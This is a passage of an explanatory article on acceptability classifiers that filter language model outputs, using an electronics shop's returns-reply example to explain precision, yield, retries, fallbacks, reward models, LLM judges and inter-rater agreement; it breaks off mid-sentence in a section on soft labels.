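# Acceptability classifiers for language model outputs: filtering at inference time and measuring what is usable without editing

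## What is an acceptability classifier?

An acceptability classifier is a model that scores whether machine-written text is fit to use. Developers train it on earlier texts that people have marked acceptable or unacceptable. It can then score a new text without a correct answer to compare it with, since none is available while a language model is replying to a request. Organisations use these classifiers to keep false, irrelevant or inappropriate text from reaching users. They can also use the same kind of human judgements to estimate how much of a model's writing people could use without editing.

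Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop about returning opened headphones five weeks after buying them. A language model, called the generator, drafts a reply for the shop's support staff. The draft apologises, gives the customer 60 days to return opened goods and offers a postage label. It is polite, fluent and on topic, but it is wrong because the shop allows only 30 days.

Before any member of staff sees the draft, the shop's software sends it to the classifier with the customer's message, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. The software blocks any draft that scores below a threshold the shop has chosen, say 0.7. Engineers call a check at this point a guardrail. It runs at inference time, meaning while the generator is answering a request rather than during training. When the guardrail blocks a draft, the shop needs a fallback: a second attempt by the generator, a stock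 template, a member of staff writing from scratch, or no reply at all. When a draft passes, a support agent reads it and either sends it unchanged, changes 60 to 30 and sends it, or discards it.

A good classifier would block this draft, but no classifier is right every time, and a pass/block decision can turn out in four ways. The filter may pass an acceptable draft or block an unacceptable one, both of which are correct. It may let an unacceptable draft through, which is a false pass, or hold back an acceptable one, which is a false block. Suppose the shop's generator writes 1,000 drafts, and careful reviewers would accept 700 of them:

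| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable drafts | 570 | 130 (false blocks) | 700 |
| Unacceptable drafts | 30 (false passes) | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Delivered precision, the share of passed drafts that are acceptable, is 570 out of 600, or 95%. Recall, the share of acceptable drafts that pass, is 570 out of 700, or about 81%. Raising the threshold will usually reduce false passes and add false blocks. Which error is worse depends on the work. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, part of a guide to testing language model products, uses medical advice as an example where a false pass may be worse, and creative writing as one where a false block may be worse.

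People who build filters for harmful content define recall and false positives the other way round, because they treat bad text as the positive class. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, defines recall for guardrail models as the share of unsafe content caught. By that definition, the shop's filter has a recall of 270 out of 300, or 90%, although its decisions are the same. A "false positive" in that literature is normally acceptable text that the filter blocked.

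### Where the word comes from

The term "acceptability" comes from linguistics. Since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1950s, linguists have tested theories of grammar by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds possible. English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", and a theory of English syntax ought to explain why. Strictly, a sentence is grammatical if a formal grammar allows it, and acceptable if a speaker's intuition does, so a grammatical sentence can be unacceptable. *On the Use of Linguistic Features* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2021) gives the example "the old man the boat", which is grammatical (old people staff the boat), but most readers stumble over it and reject it.

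In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) turned this practice into a dataset for training classifiers, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including textbooks and articles, and about 70% of the sentences are acceptable. The labels are mostly those that linguists printed beside their own examples. Although other researchers had argued that acceptability comes in degrees, Warstadt and colleagues used binary labels because linguists generally design their examples to be clearly acceptable or unacceptable. When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, they agreed with the printed labels only 86.1% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement came from scanning errors, and Warstadt and colleagues attributed the rest to missing context and differences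 of dialect.

CoLA excludes sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", since no rule of grammar forbids them. A classifier trained on CoLA also reads one sentence at a time, without the question or source. It should therefore approve every line of the headphone draft, because "you have 60 days" is as good English as "you have 30 days".

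Some researchers applied the linguists' sense of acceptability to machine-written text unchanged and measured other qualities separately. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz ran the CoLA classifier on chatbot replies as one feature among several, and used other features to measure whether a reply was relevant to the conversation. For example, "Yodelling" is a relevant answer to a question about hobbies, but "Asphalt" is not. *RoMe* (2022), a metric for generated text, also feeds the score of a CoLA-trained classifier into a larger model.

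Engineers building products needed a broader definition of acceptability. In *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (2019), Challa, Upasani and colleagues at Facebook proposed filtering a weather assistant's replies before ranking them. They defined acceptability as grammaticality plus semantic correctness, meaning that a reply correctly expresses the information the system has to convey, with naturalness as a further facet. However, the classifier they built judged only grammar. If no reply was acceptable, the assistant could fall back on a bland template and a card showing the forecast.

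Two years later, a second Facebook team trained a classifier for both. In *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG*, Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021) combined the generator's input data with its reply and trained the classifier to label the pair acceptable or unacceptable. Older automatic metrics score a text by its overlap with a human-written reference, so they can't be used at inference time, when no reference exists. This classifier can, because it needs only the input and the reply. One error it caught was a sentence stating that the football club Chievo Verona "is voiced by" Rolando Maran, who was in fact its manager. The sentence is grammatical, so checking the English alone would not reveal the error.

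In this work, "correct" still meant only that the text was faithful to a handful of data fields. The headphone draft is harder to judge because its mistake is about the shop's returns policy, which the customer's message does not contain. The classifier can check the claim only if the shop supplies the policy as well. Otherwise it has to rely on whatever regularities its training labels contained.

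Work on open-ended questions added relevance and appropriateness as criteria. *SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) collected Korean questions on sensitive subjects, along with machine-written answers, and defined an acceptable answer as "harmless, but non-evasive". Annotators first decided whether an answer fitted the question, and then whether it was acceptable. For example, if a user asks whether to invest in Samsung, a model can acceptably reply that share prices are hard to predict and that investors should be careful, but it would be unacceptable to make a prediction or flatly refuse to answer.

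As the meaning of acceptability widened, it became less objective. Challa and colleagues called acceptability objective, in contrast to naturalness, which they considered subjective. Lee and colleagues describe judging acceptability as subjective, which seems hard to avoid with questions like theirs. Acceptable text now means text that is true, relevant and appropriate to its purpose, by the standard of whoever has to use it. A reviewer can check some of this by looking it up, but reasonable reviewers differ on the rest.

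### Moderation models, reward models and LLM judges

People often confuse acceptability classifiers with several other kinds of model that score text. A safety moderation model, for example, detects harmful content. The headphone draft would very likely pass one, because a wrong returns date isn't hateful, dangerous or obscene. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's library of small classifiers of this type, most of which detect a particular harm, such as explicit hate, stigma or covertly dangerous advice. But the library also includes a detector for unfaithfulness, meaning text not grounded in the source material supplied, which is a question of acceptability.

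Newer moderation models are even closer to acceptability classifiers, because the developer writes the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that apply a developer's own written policy at inference time. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at the bank Capital One that takes a user's input and a list of policies and judges whether the input complies with or violates each one. A shop could presumably use such a model as an acceptability classifier by writing a policy that replies must answer the customer's question and must not misstate the returns period. It is unclear how well this would work, since Kazemi Rad and colleagues made their training data from public safety datasets, which cover harm rather than customer service.

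A reward model ranks outputs, usually so that developers can train a generator to write more like the preferred ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard form, which learns from pairs of texts where a person preferred one to the other. If drafts A and B receive scores r(A) and r(B), the modelled probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

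The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give A a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of −5 and −7. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score means "good enough to send". If both drafts falsely promise 60 days, the more graciously worded one can still score much higher. An acceptability classifier learns from judgments of single texts, so its score can at least reflect whether a draft is acceptable.

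Reward models can also be used at inference time. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes N candidates and the system uses the one with the highest reward. This always returns an output, even if every candidate is poor. Setting a minimum score, below which the system sends nothing, turns the procedure into a filter, but someone still has to choose that minimum. Outcome reward models are even more similar to acceptability classifiers. Developers train them on labels of right or wrong, mostly for reasoning problems such as school mathematics, using the same kind of loss function as an ordinary yes/no classifier. The main difference is that their labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether a reviewer would use the text.

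An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines it as one model combined with one prompt containing the criteria. Using a judge requires no acceptability labels or training, and its users can change the standard by editing the prompt. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, considered both an LLM judge and a fine-tuned model in a design record, *Output guardrails* (2024). The team expected a fine-tuned model to be accurate but to need a large training set and later retraining. With a pilot due, it chose a single prompted call to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and noted that it would therefore have no evidence-based comparison of the two approaches.

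The website hamel.dev advises "almost never" using a slow or non-deterministic LLM judge as a live guardrail, because guardrails typically have only a few milliseconds to run. AdaGuard, a trained LLM judge, averaged 2.64 seconds per example in its fastest mode and 11.55 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning on every policy. Those delays would annoy someone waiting in a live chat but hardly matter for a draft that sits in a queue until a support agent opens it.

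### One judgement, two uses

The advice about speed depends on the distinction between guardrails and evaluators in hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* A guardrail judges each output before anyone receives it. An evaluator runs afterwards, often in batches, and its results are used in dashboards and tests rather than to block outputs. The same model can do both jobs. Achintalwar and colleagues report that IBM ran its detectors on live outputs in an internal lab for testing prompts, and also used several of them to measure the proportion of models' answers that were harmful on two safety benchmarks.

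Human judgements have the same two uses. When a reviewer marks the headphone draft unacceptable, that verdict becomes a training example for the classifier, which will later judge single drafts. The verdict also counts towards an estimate of the usable share, which is the share of outputs that reviewers judge they could use without editing. If reviewers look at a random sample of 200 drafts and would send 140 of them unchanged, the usable share is about 70%, with a sampling error of about six points. This estimate is valid only if "acceptable" means "I could send this as it is", because reviewers who also accept drafts that need a small repair are measuring something else. The sample also has to be taken before filtering. A sample of the drafts that passed the filter in the table above would give a figure near 95%.

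A classifier can estimate the share of acceptable drafts accurately even when many of its individual decisions are wrong, because false passes and false blocks can cancel out in the total. Suppose the filter in the table made 130 false passes as well as its 130 false blocks. It would pass 700 drafts, exactly as many as are acceptable, so its pass rate would be a perfect estimate of the acceptable share even though 260 of its 1,000 decisions were wrong. Customers would still receive the 130 unacceptable drafts it passed.

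The usable share, which is based on reviewers' opinions, also differs from the unedited share, which is the share of outputs that logs show people sent or kept without editing. If an agent adds the customer's name to a draft that was already good, the unedited share falls but the usable share stays the same. If an agent in a hurry sends the 60-day promise, the unedited share rises, even though no careful reviewer would have accepted that draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), on replies to patients' messages, counts as failures both drafts that need so much editing that they save no work and poor drafts that are sent to the patient unedited.

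Logs can also record how often people start from a model's draft, which differs from how often they send it unedited. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a system in which clinicians could choose "Start with Draft" when answering a patient. That choice shows only that the clinician began with the machine's text. Measuring how much of that text reached the patient requires comparing the draft with the sent message, for instance by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

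## What does filtering change about the outputs people receive?

A filter improves the average draft people see only by withholding drafts. Suppose the electronics shop switches to a more lenient filter. The generator still writes 1,000 drafts, one for each customer request, and 700 are acceptable. The new filter passes 90% of the acceptable drafts and 20% of the unacceptable ones, so support agents receive 630 acceptable drafts and 60 unacceptable ones. Delivered precision is 630 out of 690, or 91.3%.

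Without the filter, though, the agent would have received an acceptable draft for 70% of requests, compared with 63% with it. The filter blocked 240 bad drafts and 70 good ones, leaving the agent with no draft for those 310 requests. Delivered precision excludes these requests. Yield per request is the share of all requests that end with an acceptable draft, which is 63% here.

Both figures can be calculated from three quantities: a, the share of drafts that are acceptable; r, the filter's recall; and f, the share of unacceptable drafts the filter passes.

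delivered precision = ar / (ar + (1 − a)f)

yield per request = ar

With one draft per request, the yield can't exceed a, the share of drafts that are acceptable, because recall can't exceed 1. Delivered precision can exceed a, but it depends on the generator as well as the filter. The same filter would give a delivered precision of 75% if only 40% of the drafts were acceptable, and almost 98% if 90% were.

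The rates of 90% and 20% are invented, but real filters involve the same trade-off. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on verifiers, the usual name in mathematics and coding for models or programs that check answers. One language model in the review passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and blocked 16.2% of right ones. A reward model, tested on different data, passed 2.0% of wrong answers but blocked 39.2% of right ones. The language model's error rates would give the shop a delivered precision of about 85% and a yield of 59%. The reward model's error rates would raise precision to almost 99%, but the yield would fall to 43% and more than half of all requests would get no draft.

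Generators can also raise their precision by attempting less. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), on training a language model to answer customers, notes that rewarding precision alone encourages short replies, unanswered questions and handovers to a human. The paper therefore also scores coverage, meaning how fully a reply includes the points a human operator made.

Whether the shop should filter depends on how much harm a bad draft does. If each acceptable draft that arrives counts as a gain of 1, each unacceptable one as a loss of c, and a missing draft as 0, the unfiltered system scores 700 − 300c and the filtered one 630 − 60c. Filtering is therefore better when c is above about 0.29. If agents spot errors within seconds, c may be lower than that, and the shop would do better without the filter. If drafts go straight to customers, the harm from a false promise of a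 refund could easily exceed the benefit of a good reply.

That calculation values a missing draft at zero, which is an assumption about the fallback. The table shows what happens if the shop instead generates one more draft whenever the filter blocks the first.

| Per 1,000 requests | Acceptable draft | Unacceptable draft | No draft | Delivered precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70.0% |
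| Filter, no second attempt | 630 | 60 | 310 | 91.3% |
| Filter, second drafts 70% acceptable | 825 | 79 | 96 | 91.3% |
| Filter, second drafts 40% acceptable | 742 | 97 | 161 | 88.4% |

The filtered system gives more customers an acceptable draft than the unfiltered one only when it makes a second attempt. The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because the generator has already failed once on most of the blocked requests. In that row, the second attempt still helps but lowers delivered precision.

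### Facebook's weather experiment

At Facebook in 2019, Challa and colleagues measured a filter's effect on the output of four text generators they had built, all now obsolete. Three were small neural networks trained on human-written weather reports, and the fourth retrieved old reports and swapped in new details. Each generator wrote three responses to each scenario, such as London at 32 degrees Fahrenheit with heavy blowing snow. Crowdworkers judged the 33,000 responses for grammar, and the dataset also records whether they conveyed the right information.

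The experiment compared two ways of choosing a response. In the first, a simple language model ranked all the candidates by how typical their wording was, and the top-ranked one was chosen. In the second, a classifier removed candidates it classified as ungrammatical before the ranking. Challa and colleagues set this filter to 98% precision. Its recall at that setting was 72.8%, so it removed more than a quarter of the grammatical responses.

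The filter cut the share of ungrammatical top choices from 29.4% to 2.4%. The share with wrong information also fell, from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter's training labels covered only grammar. Challa and colleagues warn that, despite this drop, a grammar filter isn't enough to catch factual errors.

In about 12% of scenarios, none of the candidates was grammatical. A ranker has to return one of them anyway, so these scenarios account for about 12 percentage points of its 29.4% rate of ungrammatical choices. A filter can reject all the candidates and leave the reply to a template. It also falls back on the template when it wrongly rejects the only good candidates, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens. The 2.4% is therefore good evidence about precision, but the yield per request is unknown.

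Recall also varied widely between generators, although it was 72.8% overall. At 98% precision, the filter's recall was 96.8% and 95.5% for the two generators whose test responses were grammatical about 69% of the time. For the other two, whose responses were grammatical only about 37% of the time, it was 25.2% and 9.8%. Part of this gap arises because the generators produced different proportions of good responses. To keep 98% precision at 95% recall, a filter can pass about 4% of bad responses from the better generators but only about 1% from the worse ones. A weak generator therefore needs a more accurate filter, and without one, users don't receive most of its good responses. Challa and colleagues also suspected that the retrieval system, which had the lowest recall, made different kinds of errors from the neural networks.

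Existing training data did not help filter the weather responses. A filter trained on a large collection of essays by students learning English, with grammatical errors already marked, reached 62.4% recall at 98% precision on other student essays. On the weather responses, its highest precision was 56.8%, slightly below the roughly 58% that passing every response in the test set would have given. Adding the essays to the weather data cut recall from 71.9% to 52.5%.

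Students and generators make different mistakes. The weather generators repeated words ("with cloudy skies with snow showers") or left out "degrees", and neither mistake matched any error category in the student essays.

Current language models rarely make slips like these, but the problem of unsuitable training data remains. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software by themselves. They trained a "critic" to score an agent's attempts at a task. A critic trained only on one collection of benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting whether real users would keep the agent's code. On a second benchmark, when it picked one of eight attempts at each task, its picks succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

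### Choosing among several drafts

When the generator writes one draft per request, the yield can't exceed the generator's success rate. Writing several drafts raises that limit to the share of requests for which at least one draft is acceptable. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) distinguishes generation, which produces the candidates, from selection, which determines which candidate the user gets.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, questions with their correct answers and had it explain each answer in a sentence or so. Some questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Others were natural language inference (NLI) problems, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three crowdworkers judged each explanation,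 and it counted as acceptable only if all three accepted it.

GPT-3's first explanation met this standard for 46.3% of CommonsenseQA questions, and at least one of five explanations met it for 79.5%. For NLI, the share rose from 31.5% to 51.2%.

These are large gains, but simple multiplication would predict larger ones. If each of the five explanations had an independent 46.3% chance, at least one would be acceptable for 1 − 0.537⁵, or about 96%, of CommonsenseQA questions. One reason for the shortfall is that the later explanations were worse. GPT-3 wrote the first by taking the most probable word at each step, and it wrote the other four with some randomness to make them differ. Only 25.1% of those were acceptable for CommonsenseQA, and 11.3% for NLI. With these lower rates, independence predicts:

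CommonsenseQA: 1 − 0.537 × 0.749⁴ ≈ 83%

NLI: 1 − 0.685 × 0.887⁴ ≈ 58%

The measured 79.5% and 51.2% are lower still, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. For example, half of the shop's requests might be easy, with a 90% chance of an acceptable draft on each attempt, and half hard, with a 10% chance. Two attempts would then produce at least one acceptable draft for 99% of the easy requests and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. If every request had the average 50% chance, the overall figure would be 75%. The difference arises because most of the acceptable second drafts are for requests whose first draft was already acceptable.

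An acceptable draft among the five is useful only if the system selects it. To build a filter, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained an existing language model with about 3 billion parameters on the crowdworkers' judgements. They then used it to choose one explanation from each set of five. The table shows how often different methods chose an acceptable one.

| Method of choosing | CommonsenseQA | NLI |
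|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The fair baseline for the trained filter is GPT-3's own probabilities, which nearly always rank the first explanation highest and require nothing extra. The filter gained about eight points over this baseline on CommonsenseQA, roughly a quarter of the possible improvement, and about seven on NLI, roughly a third. A filter given the explanation without the question scored only 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, worse than GPT-3's probabilities. Where the full filter chose differently from GPT-3, its picks were more informative and supported the answer better, but were less grammatical.

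Because every question needed an explanation, this filter always returned the best of the five, even when all were poor. Wiegreffe and colleagues contrast this with an earlier project that used GPT-3 and a filter to build a database of common-sense knowledge, and could discard bad entries. A project like that can concentrate on precision, since GPT-3 can always write more entries. The shop can't focus on precision in the same way, because each blocked draft leaves a customer waiting for a reply.

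More recent work has measured selection mainly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The best critic from Wang and colleagues, which also learned from records of real use, chose a successful attempt from eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. These figures cover only the 148 of 500 software tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. The choice of attempt made no difference on the other 352, so the gain of 15.9 points falls to about 4.7 across all 500 tasks.

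The same restriction applies to a result in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Using a learned score to choose among 32 attempts gave a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters can learn to select answers better than a majority vote does in mathematics and code, with larger gains in mathematics.

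A selector can beat a majority vote without being a good judge of candidates, because it may be better at solving the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two abilities in questions about videos. Some weak verifiers responded to an answer's position in the list rather than to the video. Some gains did come from selection, including 7.94 points over a majority vote on one test, where the verifier and the generator were different models.

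It is hard to say how far these results apply to the shop. Two good replies to a customer rarely use the same words, so there is no obvious majority answer to use as a baseline, and no program can check which reply was right. For prose, the smaller gains in Wiegreffe and colleagues' older experiment are probably a better guide to what selection adds, though current generators would produce much better replies before any selection.

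### Trying again until a draft passes

Writing eight drafts for every customer is wasteful if the first is usually good. The shop could instead write one at a time and send the first that passes. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with their critic on the same 148 tasks, allowing up to eight attempts and stopping at the first score above 0.5. The agent averaged 1.35 attempts, and its success rate was 17.7 points higher than with random choice.

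The gain may not come entirely from the critic's judgement. The critic trained only on benchmark tasks did worse than random when choosing from eight attempts, yet it still showed a gain of 12.9 points under this procedure, which is hard to explain if the gain comes from accurate scores.

Retrying until an output passes also lets through a larger share of bad outputs as the number of attempts grows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write solutions to short programming problems until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked the passing solutions with a much more thorough set. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Earlier failures don't affect the generator's later attempts, but the easy problems pass within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely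 to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct solution as 1, no solution as 0, and each false pass as a negative number. When a false pass scored −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried, because their passing solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

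Those models are now old, but *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. The study grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, and human experts then checked samples of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models that checked the same answers marked only 24.4% and 12.6% of the last group as wrong, so a developer relying on them would have greatly underestimated the error rate.

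The precision formula explains the pattern if a now stands for the chance that a draft for one particular request is acceptable. With the shop's filter, about 9% of passing drafts are unacceptable when a is 70%, 25% when a is 40%, and 67% when a is 10%.

Some requests may have no chance of an acceptable draft. If the shop's software never gives the generator the returns policy, every draft on that subject is a guess, and may be wrong in the same way each time. The filter passes 20% of unacceptable drafts. If its errors are independent from one draft to the next, allowing five attempts instead of one raises the share of these requests that get a false promise from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), because each retry gives the filter another chance to make a mistake.

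### What happens when nothing passes

A system can't keep generating outputs indefinitely until one passes the filter, and what it does when it stops matters as much as the filter's accuracy. Showing nothing works well when people can easily manage without the output. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, filters code completion suggestions, which appear in grey text as the programmer types. If the filter blocks a suggestion, the programmer carries on typing.

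de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested the JetBrains filter on live users in three programming languages. The share of displayed suggestions that programmers accepted rose by between 33% and 48%, relative to a group without the filter. This is a behavioural counterpart of delivered precision. The nearest thing to yield is the share of all code that came from suggestions, and that fell by between 10% and 14%. None of the three falls was statistically significant, with between 157 and 278 users per language, so their true size is uncertain.

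A larger test, with about 3,500 users, suggests that filtering does reduce how much suggested code people use. The model tested was a second one, which decides whether to request a suggestion at all. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%, and both changes were significant. de Moor and colleagues had set the model to prevent about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. They attribute the difference to programmers adapting to the system in ways that created more occasions for a suggestion.

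A customer who has asked a question needs a reply, so the shop needs a fallback for when the filter rejects a draft. One option is a safe template, such as an acknowledgement with a link to the returns policy. If the template were always acceptable, 940 of the 1,000 requests would end with acceptable text and 60 with an unacceptable draft. But 310 customers would get a bland reply, including 70 for whom the generator had written a good one. A shop that counts templates as successes will report a yield of 94%, so it should also report how often it uses them.

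Another option is to generate a more cautious reply. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that does this when its normal process fails, for example when it makes an invalid request to another program. The assistant bases the reply on information it already has, and it may not invent actions or bypass safety rules. The system logs what triggered each fallback and separates technical failures, such as timeouts, from cases where the rules allow no suitable action, because different teams have to fix them. The shop could keep a similar log. Several blocked drafts about returns might mean that a policy document is missing, and generating another draft wouldn't fix that.

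The remaining option is to have a person reply. In the shop, an agent would write 310 replies from scratch, 70 of them unnecessarily. That is still less writing than without a generator, but the shop needs enough staff to reply promptly. Some systems use the conversation itself to decide when to hand over to a person, without waiting for a draft to fail. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for a component that detects when a customer needs a human. At 90% recall, the component would miss one in ten of the customers who need a person.

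## Who decides what is acceptable?

An acceptability classifier learns the standard of whoever labelled its training data. Suppose the electronics shop needs to label the draft that gives a customer 60 days to return opened headphones, when the limit is 30. The shop's returns manager, who knows the limit, would mark it unacceptable. A crowd worker, who is paid to do small tasks online, would probably accept it unless the shop supplied the policy. The shop's logs might show that a busy agent sent it unchanged, which looks like acceptance. Of these labels, only the manager's would train a classifier to block the draft.

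Expert labels measure whether an output meets a professional or written standard, and they are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. Experts also make mistakes. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

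Crowd labels measure how ordinary readers judge a text, and they are far cheaper. For the Korean dataset SQuARe, Lee and colleagues paid workers 100 to 120 won per question. At that rate, having three workers each answer three questions about a reply would cost around 1,000 won, or less than a dollar. But crowd workers may lack the knowledge or patience to judge well. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined why crowd workers misjudged factual statements. Some answered at random, and some guessed after failing to find relevant information. Others found a fact-checker's verdict but changed their answer to suit their own opinion.

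Traces of behaviour show whether people sent an output, edited it or threw it away. Once software records these actions, each label costs almost nothing, and companies such as Atlassian train filters on them. But people sometimes send bad drafts and edit good ones, and drafts that nobody saw leave no trace.

### Writing the standard

Experts and crowd workers both need written instructions that start with definitions. "The reply must be helpful" is too vague to settle an argument. The shop could require that a reply answers the customer's question, that every statement about returns matches the current policy, and that an agent could send it without editing. Small omissions in a definition can cause a lot of disagreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), on labelling sentences that express an evaluation, concludes that guidelines must state whether implied evaluations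 count. It also recommends asking annotators to mark the words behind each label, because the researchers could not tell what their annotators had reacted to. A reviewer at the shop, for example, would highlight "60 days".

No definition covers every draft, so the standard also needs borderline examples, each with a verdict and an explanation. A good way to find them is to have two people label the same items and see where they differ. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can detect mental health crises, did this with two experts over three rounds of 60 items. After each round, the experts discussed their disagreements and the research team updated the guidelines. By the third round, the experts agreed well enough for one person to label each remaining item, and the team used the difficult cases to train new annotators.

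A filter has to pass or block each output, so reviewers should give a yes/no verdict. They should also give a reason, since a bare "no" could mean the reply was false, irrelevant or rude. Lee and colleagues asked workers to explain each verdict and let them choose several reasons. Reviewers may still draw the line between yes and no in different places. In *NewsBench*, experts disagreed mostly because some applied the standard more strictly than others, not because they saw the facts differently.

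Someone then has to settle the remaining disagreements, a step called adjudication. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test of AI tutors, pairs of annotators first discussed their differences, and a senior researcher decided any they couldn't resolve. At a later stage, three workers voted on each item, and only 4.2% of items had no majority and went to the senior researcher. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), on the records of patients with a blood cancer, also sorted disagreements by how much they mattered, into differences of wording or detail, errors that would not change a clinical decision, and different clinical conclusions. A shop that sorted its disagreements this way would see which ones needed a new rule.

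### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the drafts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

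Suppose two reviewers at the shop each label two batches of ten drafts.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.55 |
| Batch B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

Batch A has 20 labels, of which 14 are "accept" and 6 are "reject". The chance that two labels drawn at random differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.2, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.442 = 0.55. In batch B, 18 labels are "accept" and 2 are "reject". The expected disagreement is only 0.189, slightly less than the observed 0.2, so alpha is just below zero. The reviewers never both rejected the same draft in batch B, so there is no evidence that they can recognise a bad one. Careful reviewers may therefore get a low alpha when the generator is very good, because they have few bad drafts to be tested on.

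By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is good and one below 0.67 is too low to support firm conclusions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) applies these cut-offs. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, makes a similar correction for pairs of raters. Both measure how consistent raters are, so they can be high even when the raters are wrong. For example, two agents who wrongly believe that customers have 60 days would agree perfectly about the headphone draft.

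### Turning votes into training labels

If three reviewers label each draft, the shop has to decide what to train the classifier on when they disagree. The table shows four options, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

| Reviewers who accept | Majority vote | Acceptable only if all accept | Unanimous drafts only | Full spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | left out | 0.67 |
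| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | left out | 0.33 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice between majority and unanimity can change the results a great deal. If 80% of the shop's reviewers would accept a draft, three reviewers chosen at random would give it a majority 90% of the time, but all three would accept it only 51% of the time (0.8³). The shop's usable share would therefore look much lower under the unanimity rule, even with the same drafts and reviewers. Wiegreffe and colleagues required all three votes for their explanations and Lee and colleagues required two, so their acceptable shares aren't comparable.

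Majority vote works well when most disagreement comes from carelessness. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 German TikTok items that crowd workers had checked for hate speech. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Training only on unanimous items would give cleaner labels but leave out the borderline cases that the classifier will later have to label.

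Keeping the full spread gives the classifier a fraction, called a soft label, as its target. If q is the share of reviewers who accepted a draft and p is the classifier's score, training minimises

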